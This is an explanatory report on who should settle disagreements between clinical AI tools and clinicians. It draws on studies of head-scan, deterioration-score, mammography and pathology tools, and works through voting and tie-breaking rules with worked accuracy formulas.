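# Who decides when clinical AI tools disagree or are all uncertain

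## The tools, the disagreements and the possible arbiters

A clinical AI tool is a program with a stated medical task, such as finding bleeding on a head scan, estimating which ward patients will get worse, or recommending a treatment for sepsis. Developers generally design each tool for its own task, but hospitals run many side by side. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals. Those that used AI reported, on average, 9.4 of the 16 uses on the questionnaire. About 70% of all the hospitals used it to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret images and 41% to recommend treatments. The tools also come from different makers. Of the hospitals with image-reading AI, 73% got it entirely from sources other than their electronic health record supplier.

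Individual doctors use fewer tools. According to the American Medical Association's survey report *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of US physicians use AI, for an average of 2.3 purposes each, up from 1.1 in 2023. The most common uses, though, are summarising research and writing notes, which give tools less opportunity to disagree about a patient.

The tools and clinicians whose judgements concern the same patient form an ensemble, even if nobody planned it. Two of them disagree when they give incompatible answers or advice. Arbitration turns the conflicting judgements into one decision, and the arbiter is the person, group, rule or AI system that does this.

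### An invented patient

Ruth is invented. She is 74, has heart failure, and takes a beta-blocker, a drug that slows the heart. Years ago a surgeon put a metal clip on a weak artery in her brain. She comes to the emergency department one evening after a fall, confused and feverish, with a blood pressure of 94 over 50 and fluid on her lungs. The doctor suspects sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Within an hour there are four AI outputs on the screen:

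- An imaging tool that looks for bleeding gives her head scan a score of 0.48. It raises an alert at 0.50.
- A deterioration score, which a computer works out from her vital signs and blood results, puts her at moderate risk of getting worse overnight.
- A treatment recommender for sepsis suggests a litre of intravenous fluid.
- A general-purpose language model, to which the doctor has given the typed notes, puts her at high risk of needing intensive care by morning. Asked about her breathing, it recommends a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid from the body. Asked about her head, it replies that bleeding is possible and suggests a scan, which she has already had.

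The deterioration score and the language model disagree about how likely Ruth is to get worse. Here the doctor can see why. The score relies partly on her pulse, which the beta-blocker holds down, whereas the language model had her drug list. Often nobody can trace the cause, and real tools can differ widely. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six deterioration scores on 362,926 patient encounters. At its high-risk threshold, one AI score in commercial use, the EDI, gave a median warning of 1 hour. Another, eCART, gave 11 hours. NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can add up without a computer, gave 8 hours and outperformed two of the three AI scores overall, so an arbiter can't safely assume that the more sophisticated tool is better. Other kinds of tool also disagree. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*,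 385 of 3,902 head scans needed adjudication because two radiologists and three tools had not all read them as negative. Researchers writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, put four hospital management scenarios to six language models, five times each, and found that the models disagreed significantly.

The litre of fluid and the diuretic are a different sort of problem, incompatible advice. The recommender addresses Ruth's low blood pressure and the language model addresses her wet lungs. Each piece of advice may be sound on its own question, but the doctor cannot sensibly follow both at once. The conflict reflects a real clinical tension. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a study of how AI information affects reasoning about sepsis, describes fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as the means of restoring blood flow to the organs,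 and diuretics as a later step to prevent injury from too much fluid. A majority vote cannot settle the matter because only one tool has addressed each question. Somebody has to judge which danger is more pressing for Ruth tonight, and that is not either tool's task.

No tool gives the doctor a usable answer on whether Ruth has a bleed. The imaging score, 0.48, is almost on the alert line, and the language model has hedged. If the imaging tool's maker left patients with metal clips out of its testing, Ruth falls outside the tool's intended use, meaning the patients, inputs and purpose for which it has approval or validation. The score may then mean very little, and the number alone would not show this. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, guidance from what was then the training body of England's health service, calls this problem brittleness,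 where a tool's performance can fall off rapidly at the edge of its scope.

Some tools abstain, giving no answer when confidence is too low or the case is out of scope. EchoGo Pro, a tool that reads heart ultrasound taken under stress, rejects some scans, and *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* analysed those rejections separately from agreement and disagreement in data from 854 patients. A tool or rule defers when it passes the case to a particular person or another tool. A general language model has no comparable scope limit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) put the number of AI devices with US marketing authorisation at about 1,450 in June 2026, apparently none of them generative.

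### Measuring tools and their disagreements

Suppose a hospital runs head scans from 1,000 patients through a tool, and 50 of the patients have a bleed. If the tool flags 45 of those 50, its sensitivity, the share of patients with a bleed that it correctly flags, is 90%. If it clears 855 of the other 950, its specificity, the share of patients without a bleed that it correctly clears, is also 90%. But 95 of its 140 alarms are false, so its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are right, is only 32%.

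All three figures depend on the operating threshold, the score above which a tool calls a case positive. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* reports results at two thresholds for a newer version of the eCART deterioration score. At a threshold of 93, the score detected 51.8% of deteriorations, and 9.0% of its alarms were correct. At 97, it detected 38.6%, and 14.2% of its alarms were correct. A patient with a score of 95 would therefore trigger an alarm in a hospital that uses the lower threshold but not in one that uses the higher. Some disagreements between tools arise in the same way. Their underlying estimates may be close, but their thresholds differ because somebody chose to tolerate more false alarms or more misses.

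Calibration is how closely a tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of bleeding, about 20 should turn out to have a bleed. If 40 do, the tool is badly calibrated, and an arbiter can't directly compare its 20% with another tool's 35% because the numbers are on different scales.

For agreement between two judges the usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which strips out the agreement that chance alone would produce:

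kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two tools that each flag 10% of scans would, by chance alone, both flag 1% and both clear 81%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Human readers are often not far above that. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* found a kappa of 0.54 for junior residents and 0.66 for consultants reading mammograms in Singapore. With AI assistance, the figures were 0.60 and 0.71, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

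High agreement between tools, or between a tool and a person, is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. Say two tools each miss 10 bleeds in every 100. If the misses are independent, both tools will miss the same bleed about once in 100. If the errors are perfectly correlated, for instance because both developers trained on similar scans, both tools will miss the same 10, and the second will catch nothing the first missed. Health Education England notes that a tool may or may not fail on the cases that humans find hard, which makes its failures difficult to identify.

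Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, and it includes failing to act because no alarm went off. In a hypothetical set of 100 scans with a bleed that a tool has wrongly cleared, radiologists reading alone would catch 80 of the bleeds, and radiologists who had seen the all-clear would catch 60. The 20 additional missed diagnoses would be due to automation bias.

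### Who or what could decide

The obvious arbiter for Ruth is the doctor at her bedside, who has information that no tool has. The doctor has examined her and can ring her daughter, who may report that Ruth's confusion began before the fall, or that after her last stay in intensive care she said she would not go back. Clinicians interviewed by Health Education England said they weigh patient history, test results, expert opinion, patient preference and intuition together, and learn over years when to disregard one of them. They also said that this process is prone to bias, and there is evidence that it often goes wrong in difficult cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), 228 physicians worked through written sepsis cases selected for their complexity. Without AI advice, they chose the optimal treatment in 106 of 225 decisions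 (47.1%). The experiment involved only one tool, but the result matters for any group of tools, because "the clinician decides" is a poor rule if it means that the clinician's first opinion wins.

A second clinician or a panel can look at the case afresh, and may have a specialism that the treating doctor lacks. A panel can also examine the disagreement itself. In breast screening, as *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes, the arbitrators can see both earlier readers' opinions and the areas they marked on a diagram. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, a legal analysis that compares several ways of settling conflicts between physician and machine, describes second-opinion review as sensitive to context but resource-intensive and itself open to subjectivity. For Ruth, at nine in the evening, such a review would probably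 be one phone call to the intensive care team.

A fixed rule can take into account how often each tool has been right over thousands of earlier patients, which no individual carries in their head. It is also quick and handles similar cases the same way. For example, a hospital might decide that any head-scan score between 0.40 and 0.60 goes to a radiologist within 30 minutes, and that the patient stays under observation until then. This is a small escalation rule, meaning a written rule that sets out which cases go to whom, with what information, how fast, and what happens meanwhile. A fixed rule can fail in cases its drafters did not foresee. Unless they included an exception for metal clips, the rule will treat Ruth's 0.48 like anyone else's, and a meaningless score of 0.30 would not reach the radiologist at all.

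Another AI system could act as arbiter. It could take in all four outputs, the whole record and the relevant guidelines within seconds, which no person can do. But it has only what someone has recorded, so the daughter's account is missing until the doctor types it in. It may also share the errors of the tools it is judging. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, a 2025 examination of AI systems that imitate a team of specialists, warns against treating repeated agreement as a second opinion and recommends passing unresolved conflicts to clinicians. An AI arbiter is also not independent of the person consulting it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found that what clinicians tell a model can steer it toward either kind of recommendation.

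Patients are a partial exception to this list. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a patient cannot reasonably settle a dispute between a doctor and a model without the means to assess either, and that the decision stays with the clinician. That seems right for deciding whether Ruth is bleeding, but less so for deciding whether she should go to intensive care. Her own wishes are the best evidence for that decision, although she is too confused tonight to state them.

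### People facing several AI advisers

In practice the arbiter is usually a person looking at several outputs, a situation researchers had studied little until recently. In *Advice from artificial intelligence*, Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024) reviewed 120 articles on how people seek and use AI advice, in medicine and elsewhere. They concluded that research had not sufficiently examined agreement and disagreement among multiple advisers, and they listed reactions to conflicting AI advisers as a topic for future work. People give less weight to human advisers who contradict one another. Baines and colleagues expected this effect to be stronger with AI, because people may regard all AI as much the same and be unable to explain a contradiction. Telling them that the systems use different data and algorithms might soften the reaction.

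Experiments published since then fill part of the gap. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba gave lay participants advice from one, three or five AIs, each right in exactly 70% of cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Their final answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% correct on income), but five AIs gave no significant gain over one on any task.

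The details are more worrying than the averages. When participants began with the right answer and the majority of a three-AI panel was wrong, they kept their answer on the income task 60% of the time if one AI dissented, but only 21% of the time if the panel was unanimous. This over-reliance, or following wrong advice, showed the same pattern on the other two tasks. Dissent also made participants less likely to accept correct advice. When they began with the wrong answer and the majority was right, they switched to the right answer in 90% of cases with a unanimous panel and 46% with a split one. With five AIs divided three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task.

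In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two parts. People followed the advice more when they saw the parts agree, but seeing them disagree made no difference. The researchers had fixed the system's accuracy at 75% whether or not the parts agreed, so participants had no reason to trust the advice more when they agreed, and were not wrong to ignore disagreement. They might have used disagreement if it had predicted errors, as Mishra and colleagues say it can in deployed systems. The result also seems hard to reconcile with an earlier experiment by Lu, Wang and Yin (2024). As Mishra and colleagues summarise it, a second opinion that disagreed with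 an AI made people rely on the AI less, whether or not it was right.

Only Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment used panels of AIs, and their participants, like Mishra's, were not making clinical decisions. Both teams set questions with two possible answers. Neither team tested what people do with advice like Ruth's, where one tool recommends giving fluid and another recommends removing it.

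## How often specialised tools disagree and what it signals

In the experiments above, researchers set in advance how often the AI advisers disagreed. Measuring how often marketed tools disagree requires running several of them on the same patients, which few teams have done.

### Three tools on the same head scans

*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, published in September 2026, is one of the fullest comparisons and covers 3,902 scans from a large emergency hospital in Stockholm. During normal care, the on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, had read each scan, and a board-certified radiologist had reread it within a few days. The researchers then ran three commercial tools on the same images at the makers' default thresholds. Both radiologists and all three tools found no bleed in 3,517 scans. A radiologist reviewed the other 385, referring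 the hardest to a neuroradiologist, and the review confirmed a bleed in 176 patients. Two makers asked for anonymity, so their tools are called A and B.

| Judge | Bleeds found, of 176 | Sensitivity | False alarms | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 152 | 86.4% | 21 | 87.9% |
| Second radiologist | 168 | 95.5% | 17 | 90.8% |
| Tool A | 108 | 61.4% | 105 | 50.7% |
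| Tool B | 112 | 63.6% | 94 | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 159 | 90.3% | 39 | 80.3% |

Tool A found only 108 of the 176 bleeds, so at least 68 bleeds (39%) divided the judges. At least about a quarter of the contested scans showed a bleed, compared with 4.5% of all scans. This lower limit assumes that those 68 were the only contested bleeds and that all 209 reviewed scans without a bleed were also contested. A split was therefore a good reason for an arbiter to look again, although most contested scans turned out to be clear.

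The tools produced different kinds of false alarm. Of Tool A's 110 false findings, 85 were at the falx, a fold of membrane between the two halves of the brain, or at the large veins beside it, compared with 7 of Tool B's 98. Tool B more often marked ordinary brain tissue (23) or image artefacts (11), and in 17 cases the reviewers found nothing to explain the mark. Aidoc's largest group, 14 of 39, were meningiomas, which are usually benign tumours. A radiologist who knows this can be sceptical when Tool A alone marks the falx, and take it more seriously when it marks somewhere else.

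The two radiologists' misses overlapped far more than would be expected by chance. The first missed 24 bleeds, including all 8 that the second missed. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about one miss. The second radiologist may have had access to the first report, which would help explain the overlap. Between them, the tools caught all eight, and Aidoc caught six. The bleeds that people missed were mostly very small, shallow collections of blood over the surface of the brain.

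The study's figures for a radiologist working with a tool need more caution because they assume the radiologist accepts every true alarm and dismisses every false one. The study puts the first radiologist and Aidoc together at 96.0% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity, about as good as the second radiologist. It counts a scan as positive if the radiologist called it positive or if the tool *correctly* did, so the total includes Aidoc's 17 additional bleeds but excludes its 39 false alarms. A radiologist who accepted every alarm would have had between 39 and 60 false positives instead of 21, and the share of positive calls that were right would have fallen from 89% to between 74% and 81%. One who dismissed some true alarms would have lost part of the gain in sensitivity. The Stockholm researchers call the combined figures an idealised upper bound and plan to test Aidoc in clinical use.

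### A weak judge against a strong one

The same totals show that when two approved tools disagree, one can be much more likely to be right than the other. When only Tool A raised an alarm, the alarm was right in at most about a fifth of cases, because Aidoc missed only 17 bleeds in total and at least 66 of Tool A's false alarms were on scans that Aidoc had cleared. When only Aidoc raised an alarm, the alarm was right in at least 57% of cases. An arbiter who gave the two tools equal weight would ignore useful information.

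All three tools had both European and US marketing clearance, so a hospital could not have seen the gap from their labels. The published literature would not have helped much either. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a meta-analysis of 51 studies, reports a pooled sensitivity of 94.5%. A hospital that bought Tool A or Tool B based on that average would have expected it to miss about one bleed in 18, but each missed more than one in three on the Stockholm scans.

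Frequent disagreement can mean that either the tool or the clinician is unreliable. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* compared a single tool with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans and found at least one discrepancy in 546 of them (84%). The definition was strict, requiring the tool and the report to match on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. A thoracic radiologist who reviewed the discrepant scans agreed with the original report in all but two, so the hospital could learn a good deal about the tool from a disagreement but very little about the patient.

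How often the AI is right in a disagreement also depends on the human reader. In the Singapore mammogram readings, which again involved one tool, consultants and junior residents agreed with the AI at similar rates, 84.1% and 81.4%. But *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports that the AI was right in 55% of its disagreements with consultants and 67% of those with junior residents. An arbiter could not have judged from the agreement rate alone how much weight to give either side.

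### Different thresholds and different miscounts

Some disagreements follow a pattern that an arbiter can learn. *AI detection of knee joint effusion from radiographs* (Huhtanen, Nyman and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools, BoneView and RBfracture, on 123 side-on X-rays of injured knees. Radiologists judged that 69 of the knees had an effusion, a build-up of fluid in the joint. BoneView found 42% of these and raised no false alarms, while RBfracture found 75% and raised five. Cohen's kappa between the tools was only 0.49.

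Almost all the disagreements behind that kappa ran in one direction. The tools disagreed on 30 X-rays. In 29 of those, only RBfracture reported an effusion, and it was right in 24. BoneView found just one effusion that RBfracture had missed, so using both tools added almost nothing. Huhtanen and colleagues conclude that the two mainly operate at different points on the trade-off between misses and false alarms. They had only yes-or-no outputs, so they could not test this by moving a threshold, and RBfracture may also be the better detector. Either way, on this small sample, a positive from BoneView is close to conclusive, but its negative is a weak reason to overrule a positive from RBfracture.

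How two tools disagree may vary from one finding to the next. In *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues (2026) compared two tools on 1,707 chest X-rays, checking their results against CT scans. One tool was more sensitive for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, and the other was more specific for all three. The order seemed to reverse for air around a lung, though there were few cases. The tools did not differ significantly for cloudy areas within the lungs. A hospital that assumed one tool was always the more cautious would sometimes be wrong.

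Other disagreements arise because tools mistake one thing for another. In *Comparative performance of PD‐L1 scoring by pathologists and AI algorithms*, Plass, Olteanu and colleagues (2025) had two tools and six pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells carrying PD-L1 in 51 lung cancer samples. PD-L1 is a protein that helps doctors predict whether immunotherapy will work, and treatment decisions depend on whether the figure reaches 1% or 50%. When the samples were sorted into the three bands these limits create, the pathologists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.66, calculated with a version for more than two raters. Against the pathologists' median score, Visiopharm's tool reached 0.55 and Roche's uPath only 0.16.

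In one sample the pathologists' figure was 75%, Visiopharm's was 60% and uPath's was 45%, so only uPath's fell below the 50% limit. The marked-up images suggested a cause, since both tools had counted dead tumour cells as living ones and uPath had also counted macrophages, a type of immune cell, as tumour cells. A pathologist who can see which cells each tool counted can often settle such a dispute, but the two percentages alone don't show this. The study was small and came from one institution. It had no data on how the patients responded to treatment, so the pathologists' median is the best available standard, though it could be wrong.

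### Why equally accurate models disagree

Two models with the same design, training data and overall accuracy can still give the same patient different diagnoses. This is called predictive multiplicity. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it makes few errors on the training images. Many different settings of those numbers would work, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random values it started from. Nearly all these settings give the same answer on typical images, but they can differ on images close to the border between two diagnoses, because the training data don't determine exactly where that border lies.

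Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect by training 1,500 research models on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and model design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. The copies were not unanimous on 1.2% of the blood-cell images with one design and on 50% of the breast ultrasounds with another.

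The 50% is less alarming than it sounds, because one dissenting copy out of 50 is enough to put an image in that group. Two copies picked at random disagreed on about 11% of the same ultrasounds. Lockfisch and colleagues therefore also use a measure of pairwise agreement, the chance that two randomly chosen copies give a patient the same diagnosis. If there are M copies and n of them choose a particular diagnosis, then

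pairwise agreement = (sum of n × (n − 1) over all diagnoses) / (M × (M − 1))

Suppose 45 of 50 copies call a breast lump benign and 5 call it malignant. Agreement, the share of pairs of copies that give the same answer, is (45 × 44 + 5 × 4) / (50 × 49), or 0.82. Even a 25–25 split would score 0.49, so the researchers rescale the measure to make the most even split possible score 0 and unanimity score 1. On that scale, this case scores 0.64.

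It is debatable whether the copies were equally good. On breast ultrasound their accuracies differed by up to 17.8 percentage points, but the main statistical method could not distinguish them with only 156 test images. That method checks whether the ranges of uncertainty around two accuracies overlap, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss real differences. A second test, which compares the copies image by image, detected more differences. For one design on abdominal CT, only 12% of the copies were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. So some of the disagreement that the paper treats as arbitrary is probably disagreement between better and worse copies. But a hospital would have trouble identifying the better ones, because a copy's accuracy on one set of images was a poor guide to its accuracy on the next.

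When two tools that are about equally good disagree, neither answer deserves more weight, but the patient is more likely than others to be a difficult case. If nearly all copies of a model get an image right, they necessarily agree on it, so disagreement is concentrated in the images that models often get wrong. For well-calibrated groups of models, an approximate rule called the generalisation disagreement equality states that two copies disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. The rule worked well for one model design on breast ultrasound, where the average error rate was 11.5% and two copies disagreed 10.6% of the time.

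Improving a model can change which patients' scans the tools disagree about. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced a small version of one design with a larger one, average accuracy on breast ultrasound rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and 31% of the images switched between unanimous and contested. On abdominal CT, accuracy rose by only 0.7 points, and 5% of the images switched. A software update may therefore resolve some disagreements and create new ones about scans on which the tools had agreed.

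### Answering only when every model agrees

In a system by Lockfisch and colleagues, several copies of a tool read the same image and give an answer only if they are unanimous. If they disagree, the system abstains and leaves the case to a clinician.

On breast ultrasound, single copies of one design ranged in accuracy from 74.4% to 92.2%. On average, randomly chosen pairs were right in 88.1% of the cases they answered and left 10.9% unanswered. Groups of six were right in 92.4%, which matched the best single copy, but they left 24.7% unanswered. Far fewer cases went unanswered where the models were already good. On blood cells, pairs matched the best of the 50 single copies and left only 0.4% of cases unanswered.

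These comparisons somewhat favour the groups, because the best single copy had to answer every image, including the difficult ones that the groups could skip. On the other hand, nobody could have known in advance which copy would be best, and choosing a group at random does not require knowing. Whether a group is worth using depends on who takes the cases it leaves unanswered. A clinic with a radiologist might be willing to refer a quarter of its ultrasounds to them, but a clinic that bought the tool because it had no radiologist could not. Accepting 80% agreement instead of unanimity lets larger groups answer more cases, with some loss of accuracy.

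### Errors that agreement hides

A rule like this cannot catch an image that every copy gets wrong. Even when two models disagree as often as each one errs, they share many of their mistakes. For example, two models might answer a yes-or-no question about 100 patients, with each wrong on 10 and the two disagreeing on 10. Exactly one model is wrong in each disagreement, so the disagreements account for five of each model's errors. Both models make their other five errors on the same patients. They are therefore wrong on five of the 90 patients on whom they agree, an error rate of 5.6%. If their errors were independent, that rate would be about 1%.

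Results were much worse on chest X-rays. With one design, even the best of the 50 copies got 16.4% of its test answers wrong, yet two copies disagreed only 2.7% of the time. By the same arithmetic, both copies in a pair must have been wrong about 15% of the time, so roughly nine in ten errors produced no disagreement. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute the consistent errors to biases the models share. One possible source is the training labels. Some were marked uncertain, and the researchers converted each of these to a firm yes or no, so every copy learned from the same guesses.

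Rival companies' products probably share fewer errors than copies of one model do, but they can still have the same weaknesses. *Real-world multimetric comparison of four commercial artificial intelligence solutions* (2026) tested four head-bleed tools on 436 scans from a Korean emergency room, 52 of which showed a bleed. Unlike the Stockholm tools, these four found bleeds about equally well, with sensitivities between 85% and 92% and no significant differences. All four found every large bleed and missed only small ones. For each tool, the typical missed bleed had less than a twentieth of the volume of the typical detected one. The tools may not have missed the same patients, but a second tool is likely to help least with small bleeds, where the first is weakest. The study excluded patients with surgical clips in the brain, so it would not support the tools' answers about Ruth even if all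 four agreed.

Plass and colleagues show one of the lung cancer samples that the pathologists scored above 50% and both tools scored below 50%. If the pathologists were right, a rule of accepting the tools' result when they agreed would have put the patient in the wrong treatment band without raising any doubt.

The Stockholm researchers acknowledge that nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that all five judges had cleared. They think it unlikely that many important bleeds were among them, and they may well be right. But if just one in 200 of those scans contained a bleed, there would be 18 more bleeds in the study, and Aidoc's sensitivity would fall from 90% to 82%. A hospital that reviews only its contested scans will also miss the errors that its tools and radiologists share. To find them, it has to recheck a sample of the scans on which everyone agreed, or follow the patients to see who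 comes back.

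## Voting, tie-breaking and pooling rules

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to count votes. This works even when nobody knows what caused the disagreement, and a hospital can estimate in advance how accurate the rule will be and how much staff time it will take.

### A second clinician breaks the tie

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, describe a rule for questions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma:

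1. A clinician and an AI tool each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second clinician judges the case, and that answer is final.

To work out how accurate this is, suppose that every clinician is right with probability h, that the tool is right with probability m, and that their errors are independent. The first clinician and the tool are both right with probability hm. If only one of them is right, the final answer is right when the second clinician is, which adds h × (1 − m) × h when the tool was wrong and (1 − h) × m × h when the first clinician was wrong. So

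tree accuracy = hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

The first clinician sees every case, and the second sees only the contested ones:

clinicians per case = 1 + h(1 − m) + m(1 − h)

The natural comparison is a majority vote of three clinicians, in which the third takes part only if the first two disagree:

majority accuracy = h² + 2h²(1 − h)

clinicians per case = 2 + 2h(1 − h)

If clinicians are right 80% of the time and the tool 85%, the tree's accuracy is 0.680 + 0.096 + 0.136, or 0.912, and it needs an average of 1.29 clinicians per case. The majority vote's accuracy is 0.640 + 0.256, or 0.896, and it needs an average of 2.32 clinicians. Over 1,000 cases, the tree would make 88 errors and use 1,290 clinician readings, while the majority vote would make 104 errors and use 2,320.

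Subtracting the majority vote's accuracy from the tree's gives 2h(1 − h)(m − h). The tree is therefore more accurate than the majority vote when the tool's accuracy (m) is higher than the average clinician's (h), and less accurate when it is lower. If the two are equal, both rules make the same number of errors, but the tree needs one fewer clinician per case.

The tree's answer differs from the tool's only when both clinicians contradict the tool. In the example, they correct the tool in 9.6% of cases and wrongly overrule it in 3.4%, so accuracy rises from 85% for the tool alone to 91.2% for the tree. The clinicians improve on the tool only if they are right more often than wrong when they both contradict it. With independent errors, clinicians who are right 80% of the time can improve on any tool that is less than about 94% accurate. For clinicians who are right 60% of the time, the limit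 is about 69%.

### What shared errors cost

Clinicians' errors are rarely independent, because people with similar training find the same cases hard. Berger and colleagues model this by having the second clinician and the tool each copy the first clinician's answer with some probability and otherwise answer independently. The researchers choose these probabilities to produce a given Cohen's kappa without changing the overall accuracy of either clinician or the tool.

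For two equally accurate clinicians, the probability of copying is kappa. At a kappa of 0.5, the second clinician copies the first one's answer half the time. If both are 80% accurate and the first is wrong, the second is right 40% of the time instead of 80%. The table applies the formulas to clinicians with 80% accuracy and a tool with 85%.

| Kappa between clinicians | Kappa between clinician and tool | Majority of three clinicians | Tree | Tool alone |
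|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 89.6% | 91.2% | 85.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 86.1% | 87.6% | 85.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.0% |

In the last row, the tree still beats the majority vote, but the tool alone beats both. When two clinicians contradict the tool, they are now slightly more likely to be making the same mistake than to be correcting an error by the tool.

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports a cancer-diagnosis experiment in which individuals working without AI were right 67.8% of the time and majority votes among them were right 70.5% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the votes would have been right 75.6% of the time, so shared errors removed about two-thirds of the expected gain from voting.

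### Results from six sets of judgements

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six datasets of judgements that other researchers had collected. Each dataset had one AI system, and two concerned skin cancer.

| Task | Cases | People | Tree's gain over a three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, images taken with a dermatoscope | 100 | 157 dermatologists | 10.4 points |
| Melanoma, other photographs | 100 | 145 dermatologists | 8.5 points |
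| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 132 | 7.9 points |
| Predicting whether a defendant will be rearrested | 1,000 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, first set | 52 | 111 | 10.4 points |
| Geopolitical forecasts, second set | 422 | 500 | 4.5 points |

The tree also needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the majority vote, and it outperformed even majorities of 15 people. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets. So in every dataset, when two people both contradicted the AI, they were wrong more often than right. Part of the explanation is that people agreed with one another more than with the AI in five of the six datasets, even after allowing for chance.

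The AI's higher accuracy than the average participant probably explains much of the largest gains. If errors were independent, a tree could beat a majority vote by 10 points only when the AI was at least 20 points more accurate than the participants. A hospital with a weaker tool would probably gain less.

The researchers simulated tie-breaking in these tests by taking every ordered pair of people who had judged the same case and inserting the AI's answer between them. The second person didn't know that the case was contested, whereas a real arbiter usually does. The dermatologists also saw only an image and couldn't examine the patient.

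### Why keep the human tie-breaker?

If the AI alone makes fewer errors, a hospital needs another reason to involve the second clinician. Berger and colleagues point out that people prefer to trust humans with serious decisions, that rules such as the European Union's AI Act call for human oversight, and that somebody has to be accountable. Under the tree, at least one person has endorsed every final answer without seeing the AI's. That is better evidence of human judgement than a signature under the tool's recommendation. A hospital that accepts some extra errors for these reasons should estimate how many there will be.

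Berger and colleagues also mention unexpected AI failures, which seem to me the strongest reason because they directly concern patients' safety. A tool's average accuracy doesn't show how well it will work for a patient outside its intended use, as Ruth may be, but two radiologists who agree can overrule the tool. This protection is incomplete because nobody else checks the case if the first radiologist makes the same mistake as the tool.

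Some physicians and investors would drop the human check where AI consistently does better. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in JAMA by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, makes this case for the cognitive parts of medicine. Medical Economics quotes their claim that people who step in to correct such an AI are likely to make its performance worse. Average accuracy in the six datasets is consistent with that claim, but the datasets can't show what happens with patients unlike those tested. In a reply, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement.

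However, a hospital may not be free to let a tool decide alone. Its realistic alternative is then to show the tool's advice to one clinician, who decides. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with this arrangement in ten datasets, four of them medical, again with one AI in each. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points.

The difference arose in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. When the AI was right, the person switched to its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tie-breaker who had not seen the AI's answer reached the same answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker was right only 47% of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right in most disagreements (21% of all cases, against 13%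 in which it was wrong).

Overall, tie-breakers were right in roughly 62% of contested cases, and so was the AI, so on average using a second human was as accurate as accepting the AI's answer. People who received the AI's advice settled only about 52% of the disagreements correctly. If a person must make the final decision, an independent second opinion seems much better than having someone decide with the AI's advice.

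The tree's benefit depends on how accurate the tie-breaker is. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people in the least accurate third did 17 points better under the tree than with AI advice if someone from the most accurate third broke the tie. They did about a point worse if the tie-breaker was also from the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior clinicians for this role, since they would see only the contested cases. That could still be many, because the human and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

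### Moving the tool's threshold

The tree uses the tool's output only as a yes or a no, so the tree's results depend on the tool's operating threshold. The tool's answer stands unless both clinicians contradict it. A positive final answer therefore requires a positive from at least one clinician when the tool's answer is positive, and from both when it is negative.

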